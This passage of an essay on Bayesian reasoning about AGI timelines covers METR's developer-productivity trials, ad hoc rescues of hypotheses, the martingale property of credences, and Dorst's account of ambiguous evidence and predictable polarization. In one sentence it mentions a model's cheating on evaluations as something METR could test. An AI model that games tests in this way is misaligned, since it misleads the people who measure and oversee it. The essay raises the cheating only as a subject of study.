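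METR thinks the figures are unreliable. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

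A short-timeline forecaster who says that this trial understates the benefit has a good case. Participants told METR that tasks were missing, and the tasks people hold back because they want AI's help are likely to be those where it helps most. METR agrees that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The flaws give the forecaster reason to distrust the 18% figure but don't justify substituting a larger number of the forecaster's choice. They also count against simply announcing a gain, and Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost.

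Programmers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial, in which people believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Because of that trial, someone who dismisses the measured figures can't simply rely on the reported ones instead, although the trial doesn't show that programmers are still wrong by as much.

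### When every outcome fits

Even if the second trial had gone perfectly, forecasters with short and long timelines could both have explained any result in a way that made it look like what they should have expected. A short-timeline forecaster could have attributed a speed-up to progress, no clear difference to slow adoption, and a slowdown to poor elicitation. A long-timeline forecaster could have attributed a speed-up to easy tasks, no clear difference to the limits of current AI, and a slowdown to unreliable output.

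Nobody can have expected all three results, though, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If each result has a probability of one third under both views, the views are observationally equivalent and the trial can't support either over the other. A speed-up supports short timelines only if it is more probable under that view than under the other, say 0.6 against 0.3. It would then double the odds on short timelines. But the other two results would have a combined probability of only 0.4 under the short-timeline view, against 0.7 under the other, so a result other than a speed-up would cut the odds by more than 40%.

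A forecaster who can explain any result after the fact often treats each explanation as if it had made the result almost certain, without asking how probable they thought the explanation was before they saw the result.

### Telling a good rescue from a bad one

Philosophers call a rescue ad hoc when someone adds an assumption purely to save a theory from a failed prediction. In Gershman's view, the term merely describes an auxiliary hypothesis with a low prior that makes the evidence highly probable, and Bayes' rule needs no separate penalty for it. This is true in theory, but people rarely write down their credences in auxiliaries, so we need other ways to tell whether they have been honest about them.

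The best evidence of what a forecaster believed before a trial is what they said at the time. In the worked example, someone who would have given A a credence of 0.9 before the trial should end with a credence of 0.29 in H. If they later persuade themselves that they would have given A only 0.5, they end at 0.67, which is 38 percentage points higher. Before METR's first trial, experts in economics and machine learning read a detailed description of the design, so they knew that the participants were experts working on large, familiar projects. They still predicted, on average, that AI would cut the programmers' time by 39% and 38% respectively. Those who later found it obvious that AI would be little help in such projects had probably not thought so in advance.

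A good auxiliary hypothesis also predicts something new. When Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide it. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this merely restored agreement with the experiment, whereas Le Verrier's prediction of his first planet gave astronomers a place to look. Contamination does well by this standard because it predicts that a model's scores will drop on problems written after its training, as GPT-4's did. Poor elicitation predicts that the same model will improve with better instructions. "Adoption is slow" predicts very little unless the forecaster says how long adoption will take and what should change first.

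*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that researchers can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses hold up when tested separately. Gershman's example comes from the 1920s, when Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes that indicated charged particles and Ernest Rutherford's assistants, in similar experiments, did not. James Chadwick settled the matter by watching Pettersson's assistants work under conditions in which no particles could appear, and they reported just as many flashes. Chadwick tested the observers without first deciding which physicist was right, and METR could similarly test what GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating hides while forecasters still disagree about AGI.

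We should also ask whether forecasters apply the same objection to results they like. A long-timeline forecaster who accepts METR's first trial but rejects the second because keen AI users stayed away should notice that some may have stayed away from the first trial too, a possibility that Becker and colleagues list among the explanations with unclear effects. A short-timeline forecaster who says that the first trial's models are now too old to matter can't keep citing speed-ups from studies of even older models. Becker and colleagues were more even-handed, since they discounted an earlier study that found a 56% speed-up, partly because its task probably resembled much of the models' training data, and warned that better prompting might turn their own slowdown into a speed-up.

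Finally, repeated rescues make a hypothesis less probable. Gershman observes that conspiracy theories need one doubtful assumption to support another, and that they become less probable as these assumptions accumulate. If the forecaster with a credence of 0.8 in H meets a series of unwelcome results, and each requires giving up a different, independent auxiliary with a credence of 0.5, the odds on H halve with each result.

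| Separate rescues | Credence in H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.11 |

After five rescues, the forecaster is as doubtful as the sceptic was after one. Each auxiliary was as likely as not to be true, so a forecaster who judged them one at a time might never notice their combined effect. If a single auxiliary explained all five results, the credence would stay at 0.67, its value after one rescue. A short-timeline forecaster might argue, for example, that slow adoption and poor elicitation are one problem, because people haven't yet learned to work with AI. That would reduce the forecaster's credence less than two separate auxiliaries would, but it would also commit the forecaster to expecting both problems to fade together as people gain experience.

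## Why a forecaster cannot expect the next release to confirm them

Forecasters who update by Bayes' rule can't coherently be sure that the next release will strengthen their view, even if they have an excuse ready for every bad result. They can think it will probably raise their credence, but then they must also allow for a result that would lower it by more, so that the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

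### Where the martingale property comes from

Suppose a release will either show a result E or not. The laws of probability split a credence in H into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Someone who conditionalizes will have credence P(H | E) if they see E, and P(H | not E) otherwise. The second line is therefore the average of their two possible later credences, weighted by how probable they now think each is. This average is their expected later credence, and it equals their current credence. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and philosophers call it Reflection. It holds for any number of possible results, provided that exactly one will occur and the person will learn which. Applying it to each release in turn shows that it also holds for their credence after the next ten releases.

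Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* illustrates this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who gives each possibility 50% has a 60% credence in heads. Heads would lower their credence that the coin is fair to 5/12, and tails would raise it to 5/8. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.6 × 5/12 + 0.4 × 5/8 = 0.5, which is their current credence. Dorst compares the current credence to the balance point of a bar with a weight at each possible later credence. A heavy weight close to the balance point can offset a light one further away on the other side.

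People who regularly break the rule will make bad forecasts. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, imagine someone who says every Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and every Tuesday that the chance is 20%. The two sets of forecasts cannot both be right about how often it rains, because they concern the same Fridays.

### Ann and Bob when no jump comes

Under their original table, a benchmark jump moved Ann and Bob apart. The release could also bring no jump. Ann gives that outcome a 24% chance if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 66% chance if it isn't, while Bob gives it 52% and 38%.

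| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in AGI by 2035 before the release | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| Probability of a jump | 0.634 | 0.592 |
| Credence after a jump | 0.839 | 0.162 |
| Credence after no jump | 0.459 | 0.255 |
| Average of the two, weighted by own probabilities | 0.700 | 0.200 |

Without a jump, Ann falls to 0.46 and Bob rises to 0.25, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 20. Ann has a 63% chance of gaining 14 points and a 37% chance of losing 24. Bob has a 59% chance of losing about 4 points and a 41% chance of gaining about 5. Weighted by these probabilities, each forecaster's changes average to zero.

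Both forecasters think a jump is more likely than not, so both think they will probably end up further apart. This doesn't violate the martingale property, which concerns averages. Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that an estimate is not a prediction. The best estimate of the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is five, but there is about a three in four chance of getting a different number.

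Dorst uses the property to criticize much of the work on rational polarization. The models of Jern and colleagues, Benoît and Dubra, Cook and Lewandowsky, and Nielsen and Stewart all use standard Bayesian updating. In these models, two people can diverge after learning E, and an onlooker who already knows that E is true can foresee this. The two people can't foresee it because they don't yet know whether they will learn that E is true or that E is false, which would move them the other way. According to Dorst, models that let people expect their own drift, such as Baliga and colleagues' model of people who dislike uncertain probabilities, have people update in ways they can expect to make their beliefs less accurate.

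Dorst thinks that people can often foresee their own drift, as when they pick up a book knowing it will make them more optimistic about the economy. If so, standard models leave out part of what needs explaining. His own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which can break the martingale property without anyone being irrational.

The property also doesn't limit what people expect of each other. To work out her expectation of Bob's later credence, Ann has to combine his two possible credences with her own probabilities:

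- Ann's expectation of Bob: 0.634 × 0.162 + 0.366 × 0.255 = 0.196
- Bob's expectation of Ann: 0.592 × 0.839 + 0.408 × 0.459 = 0.684

Ann therefore expects Bob to move away from her, from 0.200 to 0.196, because she thinks a jump is more likely than he does and a jump would lower his credence. Bob expects Ann to move towards him, from 0.700 to 0.684, because he thinks a jump, which would raise her credence, is less likely than she does. Ann expects the gap to grow by 0.4 percentage points and Bob expects it to shrink by 1.6. These shifts are small because the two nearly agree about how likely a jump is. A standard Bayesian can expect someone else to move further away, but can never expect to do so themselves.

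### When each side expects the other to come round

Ann's expectation about Bob is unusual. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that, under certain conditions, each of two people who disagree expects new evidence to bring the other closer. Their theorem covers averages such as the expected arrival year, and also the probability of arrival after any given date. It has three conditions:

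- The two people agree on how probable each result is in each possible state of the world.
- Their priors differ in a regular way. As the arrival date gets later, the long-timeline forecaster's probability for that date, divided by the other's, never falls.
- The possible results can be ranked, so that a higher-ranked result always favors later dates over earlier ones at least as strongly as a lower-ranked result does.

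On a yes-or-no question, the second and third conditions always hold. Each person then expects the other to move towards them, though not past them, and to move further if the evidence is more informative. One piece of evidence is more informative than another here if the other is a blurred version of it, as a pass or fail result is of the full score. If the evidence settles the question, each person expects the other to move all the way to them.

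The earlier pair of forecasters, who began at 50% and 10% on AGI by 2030, meet the conditions, since both gave a jump a 60% chance if AGI is coming by then and a 20% chance if it isn't. A jump would move them to 75% and 25%, widening the gap between them from 40 points to 50. No jump would move them to 33% and 5%, narrowing it to 28. The short-timeline forecaster gives a jump a 40% chance and so expects the other to rise from 10% to about 13%. The long-timeline forecaster gives it a 24% chance and so expects the other to fall from 50% to about 43%. Both therefore expect the gap to shrink, the first to 37 points and the second to 33, although they know a jump would widen it.

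The theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Bob because they don't meet its first condition. Since they disagree about benchmarks, they assign different probabilities to a jump both if AGI is coming and if it isn't. They do agree on how likely a jump is under each of the four combinations of whether AGI is coming and whether benchmark gains carry over. But if we treat those combinations as the possible states, the third condition fails, because a jump favors AGI when gains carry over and counts against it when they don't.

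The third condition can also fail when arrival dates are the only unknown. In an example adapted from Kartik and colleagues, one forecaster is almost certain that AGI will arrive by 2030. Another is almost certain that it will arrive later, but can't decide whether that will be before or after 2045. A coming study will produce a particular result if AGI arrives by 2030 or after 2045, but not if it arrives between those dates. The first forecaster expects that result and knows it will convince the other that AGI will arrive after 2045.

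The theorem holds because people expect evidence to favor the truth, and each thinks they know roughly what the truth is. Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that a person's credence in the true state will on average rise or stay the same, whichever state is true. The most likely result can still lower that credence. In their example, Alice has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that a roll will show another number and lower her credence to about 0.096. But a five would raise her credence enough to bring the average just above 0.1.

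Ann therefore expects the next release to raise her credence to 0.75 on average if AGI is coming by 2035, and to lower it to 0.59 on average if it isn't. A forecaster who says "the evidence will bear me out" leaves out that condition. Ann's figure of 0.75 also depends on her trust in benchmarks. If AGI is coming but benchmark gains don't carry over, the chance of a jump is only 40%, and her credence will fall to 0.61 on average.

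Shared priors restrict people further. Hanson (2002) argues in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that rational people with common priors cannot publicly foresee which way another will disagree with them. Bob will be more doubtful than Ann after the next release, whatever the result. They can both announce this now only because their priors differ. Anyone who believes that all rational people should start from the same prior would take their announcement as a sign that something has gone wrong.

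### Small steps one way and a rare large reversal

A series of small changes in one direction can, despite appearances, be consistent with the martingale property if a large change in the other direction was possible at every step but didn't happen.

At the end of 2026, two forecasters both put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at 57%, but for different reasons. Frank thinks AGI will come from a breakthrough that has a 9% chance of happening in any given year. Erin thinks AGI won't arrive before 2032 and that its arrival by 2035 depends on current methods. She gives those methods a 10% chance each year until the end of 2031 of hitting an obvious wall. She will put AGI by 2035 at 10% if they hit one and at 90% if they get through all five years. Here is how the two forecasts change if the next five years bring neither AGI nor a wall.

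| End of year | Erin | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 57% | 57% |
| 2027 | 62% | 53% |
| 2028 | 68% | 48% |
| 2029 | 75% | 43% |
| 2030 | 82% | 38% |
| 2031 | 90% | 31% |

Frank's credence falls because there is less time left for the breakthrough. At the end of 2026, his credence had a 91% chance of falling about four points over the next year and a 9% chance of rising to 100% because AGI arrived. Erin's had a 90% chance of rising about five points and a 10% chance of falling to 10%. The expected change is zero for both of them every year, yet they start in agreement and end up 59 points apart.

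At the start, Erin saw a 59% chance that her forecast would rise five years in a row, and Frank saw a 62% chance that his would fall five years in a row. Neither could have moved straight to their final forecast. If Frank had gone to 31% at once, he would have ignored the 38% chance that AGI would arrive in the first five years.

The surer a forecaster is that the next release will raise her credence, the smaller that rise can be. If Ann's credence is 0.7, she can be 90% sure that the next release will raise it by a given amount only if that amount is no more than about 8 percentage points. A larger rise would require her credence to fall below zero in the other 10% of cases. If she is 99% sure, the limit is less than one point.

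The martingale property also limits the total amount of movement. Denain and Steinhardt give a theorem that the expected sum of the squared future changes in a credence p can't exceed p(1 − p). For Ann, this limit is 0.21. The release in her table contributes about 0.034 on average, so she can't expect more than about six updates of that size in total. Similar updates at twenty releases would add up to about 0.67, and beforehand she should give less than a one in three chance to a total that large.

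### Carlsmith and the advice to update all the way

After GPT-4's release, the philosopher Carlsmith applied the martingale property to fear of AI catastrophe. He had noticed people becoming much more worried each time a better model came out, including people who had expected models to improve. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their current credence in catastrophe should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If they say 10% now and 50% once the model turns out to be scary smart, they have been surprised by something they thought likely.

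The same arithmetic applies to timelines. If a long-timeline forecaster is 80% sure that AI will beat a benchmark next year, and knows that this would raise their probability of AGI by 2035 to 50%, that probability should already be at least 40%.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these implied only about an 8% risk if such systems existed, and he realized he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing one. He soon more than doubled his estimate. But no one should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. If Bob, at 0.2, gave himself a 60% chance of later being at 0.4 or higher, those cases alone would bring his expected later credence to at least 0.24,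 which is above his current 0.2.

Some people should nevertheless expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and becoming slightly more worried, as the risk rises to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely, and that it carries a small risk which nobody can rule out in advance, should expect to grow somewhat more worried as AGI approaches, but not to jump to 50%.

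Carlsmith warns against applying the rule mechanically. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate now. He also says that a person whose old estimate was far too low should "just say 'oops'" and adopt a better one, instead of raising it gradually to look consistent. Both warnings seem right, but the second makes it harder to criticize any forecaster for violating the martingale property, because they can always describe a large change as correcting an old mistake.

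The forum post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that when someone's credence has been rising steadily, telling them to skip the intermediate steps and "just update all the way" can be bad advice. Its example is someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make it safe, and that they could find one at any time. This person's credence in a catastrophe rises a little with every month that passes without a solution, and would fall sharply if one appeared. The post allows that people should sometimes update all the way. For example, a forecaster who thought AGI was distant only because AI couldn't do a certain thing should make a large update when AI does it.

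Even when a steady trend comes from a mistake, extrapolating it may make the error worse. A commenter on the post suggests that people may be counting the same evidence repeatedly. If several forecasters shorten their timelines because of one METR report, and a reader shortens their own a little more after each announcement, the reader has probably already shortened it too much. They should lengthen it somewhat rather than extrapolate the trend.

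Forecasters also can't conclude that they are ahead of everyone else just because others keep moving towards their view. Suppose each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of being reached, and most forecasters say 90%. Someone who says 99% can expect the others to move towards them about nine times out of ten, when a milestone is reached. But their expected Brier score is 0.098, which is worse than the others' 0.090, because a single failure adds so much to their score.

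### What moving apart after every release can mean

Ann and Bob can move in opposite directions after several releases in a row without either making a mistake. If their original table applies to every release, and the answer to whether gains carry over never changes, four straight jumps would take Ann from 70% to 97% and Bob from 20% to 12%, with each jump moving them further apart. Beforehand, Ann put the chance of four straight jumps at 27% and Bob put it at 18%, so neither should be very surprised.

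They can't, however, move in opposite directions whatever a release shows. If Ann's credence would rise after every possible result, the average of her possible later credences would be higher than her current one. She must be able to describe a result that would lower her credence, and she must have given it a reasonable chance. For a jump to take her from 0.70 to 0.84, she must have thought there was at least a 17% chance of a result that wouldn't raise her credence. A forecaster who makes such a large change but says that a disappointing release was almost impossible has not updated coherently.

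Fewer restrictions apply to a widening gap. Suppose instead that Ann thinks a jump is unlikely and Bob thinks companies will probably produce one whether or not AGI is near.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a jump | 20% | 80% |
| Credence in AGI by 2035 after a jump | 70% to 90% | 20% to 22% |
| Credence in AGI by 2035 after no jump | 70% to 65% | 20% to 12% |

Ann and Bob always move in the same direction, but the gap between their credences grows from 50 points to 68 after a jump and to 53 after no jump. This happens because each moves a lot only when surprised, and they are surprised by opposite results. Neither expects to move in any particular direction, since both sets of credences have the martingale property, yet both can be certain before the release that it will leave them further apart. This is possible only because they disagree about how probable a jump is given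 the truth about AGI, so Kartik and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

An observer who looks only at release days may also be misled. A short-timeline forecaster expects frequent releases, so each month without one should lower their credence a little, and each release might then raise it again. Their credence could rise at every release without trending upward over time. To tell whether the forecaster is breaking the rule, the observer would also need to know how their credence changed in the months without a release.

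## Ambiguous evidence and polarization that can be predicted

People who update by Bayes' rule cannot expect their opinions to move in a particular direction, yet people often seem able to predict how their own opinions will change. Dorst gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion on whether philosophers can separate truths that hold by meaning alone from truths about the world. Most Oxford students thought this was possible and most Harvard students disagreed, so he could predict how each choice would change his opinion, even though choosing a university gave him no evidence about who was right. Someone new to AI forecasting who chooses between two research groups with opposite timelines is in much the same position.

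Dorst argues that such drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves a rational person unsure which credence is rational. He calls polarization "expectable" if people's estimates of their later credences differ from their current credences. This alone violates the martingale property. He calls it "predictable" if they are also confident that they will move a long way in a known direction. Dorst needs fewer assumptions to defend expectable polarization than predictable polarization.

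### Whether people really foresee their drift

Most individual cases are hard to prove, because a person who expects to become more liberal at college may also see a fair chance of becoming more conservative. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst therefore looks at pairs of opinions. In one example, Nathan has no political views yet. He gives a 50% chance to the claim that abortion is wrong and a 50% chance to the claim that guns increase safety. He treats the claims as independent, so he also gives a 50% chance that they are both true or both false. But he knows that most people accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are false. His expected later credence that the claims are both true or both false is then at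 least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, above his current 50%.

Nathan could avoid the violation by treating the claims as related from the start. Dorst replies with a more general argument that standard Bayesians can't satisfy two assumptions at once. The first is that Nathan expects his later opinions on the two claims to be correlated. The second is that he doesn't expect to see the claims themselves as less positively related than he does now. Dorst thinks both are obviously true of people like Nathan.

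The second assumption is doubtful when two claims have a common cause. Suppose a newcomer to AI forecasting gives a 50% chance that current methods are enough for AGI. If they are, "AGI by 2035" and "benchmark gains carry over to real work" each have a 90% chance of being true, independently of each other. If they aren't, each has a 10% chance. The newcomer gives an 82% chance that the claims are both true or both false, and will still give 82% after learning whether current methods are enough. Learning this will move both opinions in the same direction, as the newcomer can predict, without violating the martingale property. Dorst's second assumption rules out cases like this, where the two claims stop being related once the newcomer knows their common cause. Predictable agreement between a forecaster's views on benchmarks and on timelines is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than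 it seems.

A reader of Dorst's post raised self-selection as another problem, since people may already be liberal when they choose college rather than become liberal there. Self-selection doesn't affect Cohen's case, because he had no opinion that could have guided his choice.

### The value of evidence

Dorst needs a standard of rationality that does not assume the martingale property. He uses the value of evidence, which an update satisfies if people, before the update, would rather make every decision with their later credences than with their current ones. He and his colleagues showed in 2021 that this standard is equivalent to two others. One is that people expect their later credences to be at least as accurate as their current ones on every question. The other is that nobody can offer them bets before and after the update that together guarantee a loss.

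His first theorem concerns people who are always certain which credences are rational. For them, an update satisfies the value of evidence if and only if it has the martingale property. To see why, suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 in AGI by 2035 and knows that she will have 0.8 tomorrow whatever she learns. A bet costs 75 cents and pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035. Today she expects to lose five cents on the bet, but tomorrow she will accept it, so she shouldn't want tomorrow's credence to decide whether she bets.

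Ambiguity can remove this conflict. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, good and bad. In the good case a person becomes certain of it, and in the bad case they stay at 50%. Their expected later credence in the good case is 75%, yet they have no reason to fear the update, because it never makes them less accurate and they will pay 75 cents for a $1 bet on the good case only when they will win.

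A standard Bayesian will object that people who haven't become certain can infer that they are in the bad case. Dorst answers that this assumes people always know what they have and haven't learned. His second theorem generalizes the example. If an update might leave someone with ambiguous evidence, and at least one prior values it, then infinitely many priors value it while violating the martingale property.

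### Searching for a word

In Dorst's main example, Haley sees a string such as P?A?ET and has seven seconds to judge whether letters can replace the question marks to make an English word (here, "planet"). A fair coin toss determined whether her string has a solution (heads) or not (tails). She expects to find the word half the time when there is one, and never to think she has found one when there isn't.

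| Case | Probability | Standard credence in a word | Dorst's credence in a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word she misses | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A word she finds | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

On the standard account, Haley learns only whether her search succeeded. Her search fails in three quarters of all cases, and a word exists in a third of those, so her credence that a word exists drops to 1/3 whenever she fails. Her average later credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as her starting credence.

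Dorst thinks this leaves out that a string with a solution often looks a little like a word even to someone who can't find it, which makes a sensible person slightly more confident that there is one. In his model, Haley's credence that the string has a solution should be 2/3 when she has missed a word and 1/3 when there was none. But she can't be certain which kind of string she has, so after a failed search she doesn't know whether 1/3 or 2/3 is the rational credence. The average is now 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 58%.

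Haley can therefore expect her credence to rise, but she should still welcome the search because she can also expect it to make her more accurate. Her expected Brier score on whether there is a word is 0.25 before the search. The standard update lowers it to about 0.17, and Dorst's update lowers it to about 0.08. The exact numbers don't matter much, since Dorst proves that the average credence rises in a wide class of similar models.

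Haley can use the fact that her credence is 2/3 to conclude that there is a word only if she is sure that she has responded rationally. Although 2/3 is rational only when there is a word, she might have reached it by misreading a string that has none.

Critics can also call the comparison unfair, because Dorst's Haley responds to hints that the standard Haley ignores, and a Bayesian who learned those hints for certain would do better than both. Dorst replies that these critics assume that anyone who can distinguish two cases at all can do so with certainty. Bernhard Salow had earlier used the same link between ambiguity and predictable drift to argue the opposite, that evidence is never ambiguous in this sense because ambiguity would let rational people expect their own opinions to drift. Dorst's side seems stronger for word searches. People who give up on ?E?RT and then hear "heart" often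 feel that they should have seen it, and they did know the word all along.

### Weak evidence and ambiguous evidence

A failed search is also weak evidence, so weakness might explain the drift. Dorst uses a pair of urns to separate weakness from ambiguity. Urn A holds one black and one red marble, and urn B holds two red ones. He tosses a coin to choose the urn, then draws a marble from it. A black marble proves that the urn is A. A red one is weak evidence for B, raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. But a person who sees a red marble can know that 2/3 is the right credence, so the evidence is not ambiguous. Averaged over the possible draws, their credence in B stays at 1/2.

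He used both tasks in an experiment. Some participants, the "Headsers", could get strong evidence only when a coin landed heads, and the "Tailsers" could get it only when the coin landed tails. Within each group, some did word searches and others saw marbles. Each participant did four tasks, each with its own coin.

Among those who did word searches, Headsers finished with an average credence in heads of 57.7% and Tailsers with 36.3%, a gap of 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16 to 27). The marble groups also moved apart, but less, and the interval for the difference between the two gaps was 7 to 23 points. A general tendency to underreact to weak evidence therefore can't explain the whole effect.

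The Headsers' average is very close to the simple model's 58.3%, although the Tailsers moved further than the model's 41.7%. The experiment does not show that the participants were rational, because people who overestimate how many words they miss would also stay too confident after a failed search and produce a similar gap. It shows that Dorst could foresee the participants' drift but, as he acknowledges, did not test whether they could foresee it themselves.

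### From a small drift to a confident prediction

On average, a single search changes Haley's confidence in heads only slightly. Suppose she does 100 searches, each with its own coin, and in a typical run 50 coins land heads and she finds 25 of the 50 words. She is then certain of heads for those 25, and her probability of heads is 2/3 for each of the 25 words she missed and 1/3 for each of the other 50 strings. She therefore estimates about 58 heads and is about 97% sure that more than half of the coins landed heads. She started at 46% rather than 50% because an exact tie was possible. A standard Bayesian who found the same words would still estimate 50 heads and would be about 45% sure that more than half landed heads.

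Thomas sees a solvable string whenever the same coin lands tails, so he becomes equally sure that more than half landed tails. Both could have predicted this. When they meet, neither learns much from the other's opinion, because each expected it. They would learn more by listing the words they had found, which would settle about half of the coins. Dorst thinks people seldom have the time or memory to do this for all the evidence behind a political opinion.

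The full value-of-evidence standard rules out this result. If Haley is 90% sure that she will end up at least 90% sure of something, and she values those later opinions, she must already be at least 81% sure of it. Dorst also proves that a series of steps satisfies the full standard if every step does, so at least one step in this series must violate it.

Dorst relaxes the standard. He points out that nobody meets it, since a person who might forget anything, even what they ate last Tuesday, cannot value their future opinions on every question. He requires an update to have value only for decisions about the most detailed question the person ought to care about. For Haley, that question is how each search went and how each coin landed.

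After a failed search, Haley doubts whether her credence is rational, and a second search on top of those doubts might do more harm than good. Once she forgets the letters, she can no longer respond to any hints in them, so the rational course is to keep whatever credence she has. Her doubts then disappear, and the next search is worth doing. Although every step has value for the question she cares about, Dorst proves that, with enough searches, she can start at 50% and predict with arbitrarily high confidence that she will become arbitrarily confident.

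He concedes that some readers will reject the weaker standard. He also conjectures that predictable polarization would be impossible if updates had to have value for a combined question about both how the coins landed and which opinions about them are rational. He doesn't think this makes the drift irrational, because someone who cares only about the coins can't be blamed for taking steps that are each expected to make their opinions about the coins more accurate.

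This defence is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about the total. Haley can't lower her estimate of the total without lowering her credence in some of the coins, and she expects any such change to make her less accurate about those coins. But she does have a warning sign, because her final opinions imply that she found 25 of about 58 words, or 43%, although she had expected to find half. If she has good evidence that she finds half of all words, her 25 finds suggest that there were about 50.

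### People who dislike ambiguity

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, "ambiguity" means uncertainty about which probabilities apply. People in the model who dislike ambiguity depart from Bayes' rule in a way that lets them predict how their own beliefs will shift.

Suppose forecasters must announce a number between 0 and 1 for whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and their penalty is the squared distance from the truth. A study will have a high, neutral or low result, with probabilities of 72%, 20% and 8% if AGI is coming by then, and 8%, 20% and 72% if it isn't. With the model's measure of ambiguity aversion set to 1, a forecaster with a credence of 83% plans to announce 0.95 after a high result, 0.67 after a neutral one and 0.18 after a low one.

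The result is neutral, meaning it was equally probable whether or not AGI was coming. An announcement of 0.67 now carries a penalty four times as large if AGI isn't coming as if it is, whereas over the whole plan the expected penalty was only about 2.4 times as large. Because of this greater exposure, the forecaster would want to hedge further, by announcing 0.63, if their credence stayed the same. Baliga and colleagues assume that people update so as to remain willing to carry out their original plan, which requires this forecaster's credence to rise to 89%. For the same reason, a forecaster who started at 17% falls to 11%, so the two polarize.

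Dorst objects that such models violate the value of evidence, and the example supports him. The first forecaster's later credence, weighted by its own probabilities for the three results, averages 79%, not 83%. Nobody in this model doubts which credence is rational, so by Dorst's first theorem the update can't satisfy the value of evidence. Baliga and colleagues instead call a plan rational if it is the best one available beforehand to a person who dislikes ambiguity. That may be a good standard for choosing what to announce, but it is harder to accept for credences, since a forecaster who wants to be accurate has no reason to change its credence after an uninformative result.

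### Looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence

Dorst's theory matters most for a habit that many people regard as simply a bias. The philosopher Thomas Kelly contrasts two ways of resisting evidence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder reasons that any study suggesting otherwise must be misleading and can be ignored. Kelly calls this unreasonable because, if two equally reliable authorities disagreed, a dogmatist with no prior opinion would side permanently with whichever one spoke first.

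But participants in polarization experiments tend to study unwelcome evidence more closely instead of ignoring it. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who hears Socrates argue that humans have immortal souls. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument because he disbelieves its conclusion. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument unusually carefully, and he finds that one of its terms changes meaning halfway through. Although he looked only because of his prior belief, the flaw would give someone who believed in immortal souls just as good a reason to reject the argument.

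People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. If a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor, a supporter may credit the death penalty straight away, while an opponent looks for another cause. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person knows of. An opponent who has found a plausible alternative should therefore give the murder rates less weight than a supporter who hasn't looked for one.

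*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads Kelly as committed to the view that this uneven scrutiny is practically rational. Kelly does treat how long to spend on an argument as a practical question, which can depend on whether one has a flight to catch. How confident to be afterwards is a separate question that depends on the evidence.

As Dorst reads him, Kelly thinks the resulting polarization is rational only if people don't realize they are being selective. People who know they examined one study much more closely should expect to find more flaws in it. If they find none, they should conclude the study is better than they thought and become less confident in their own view.

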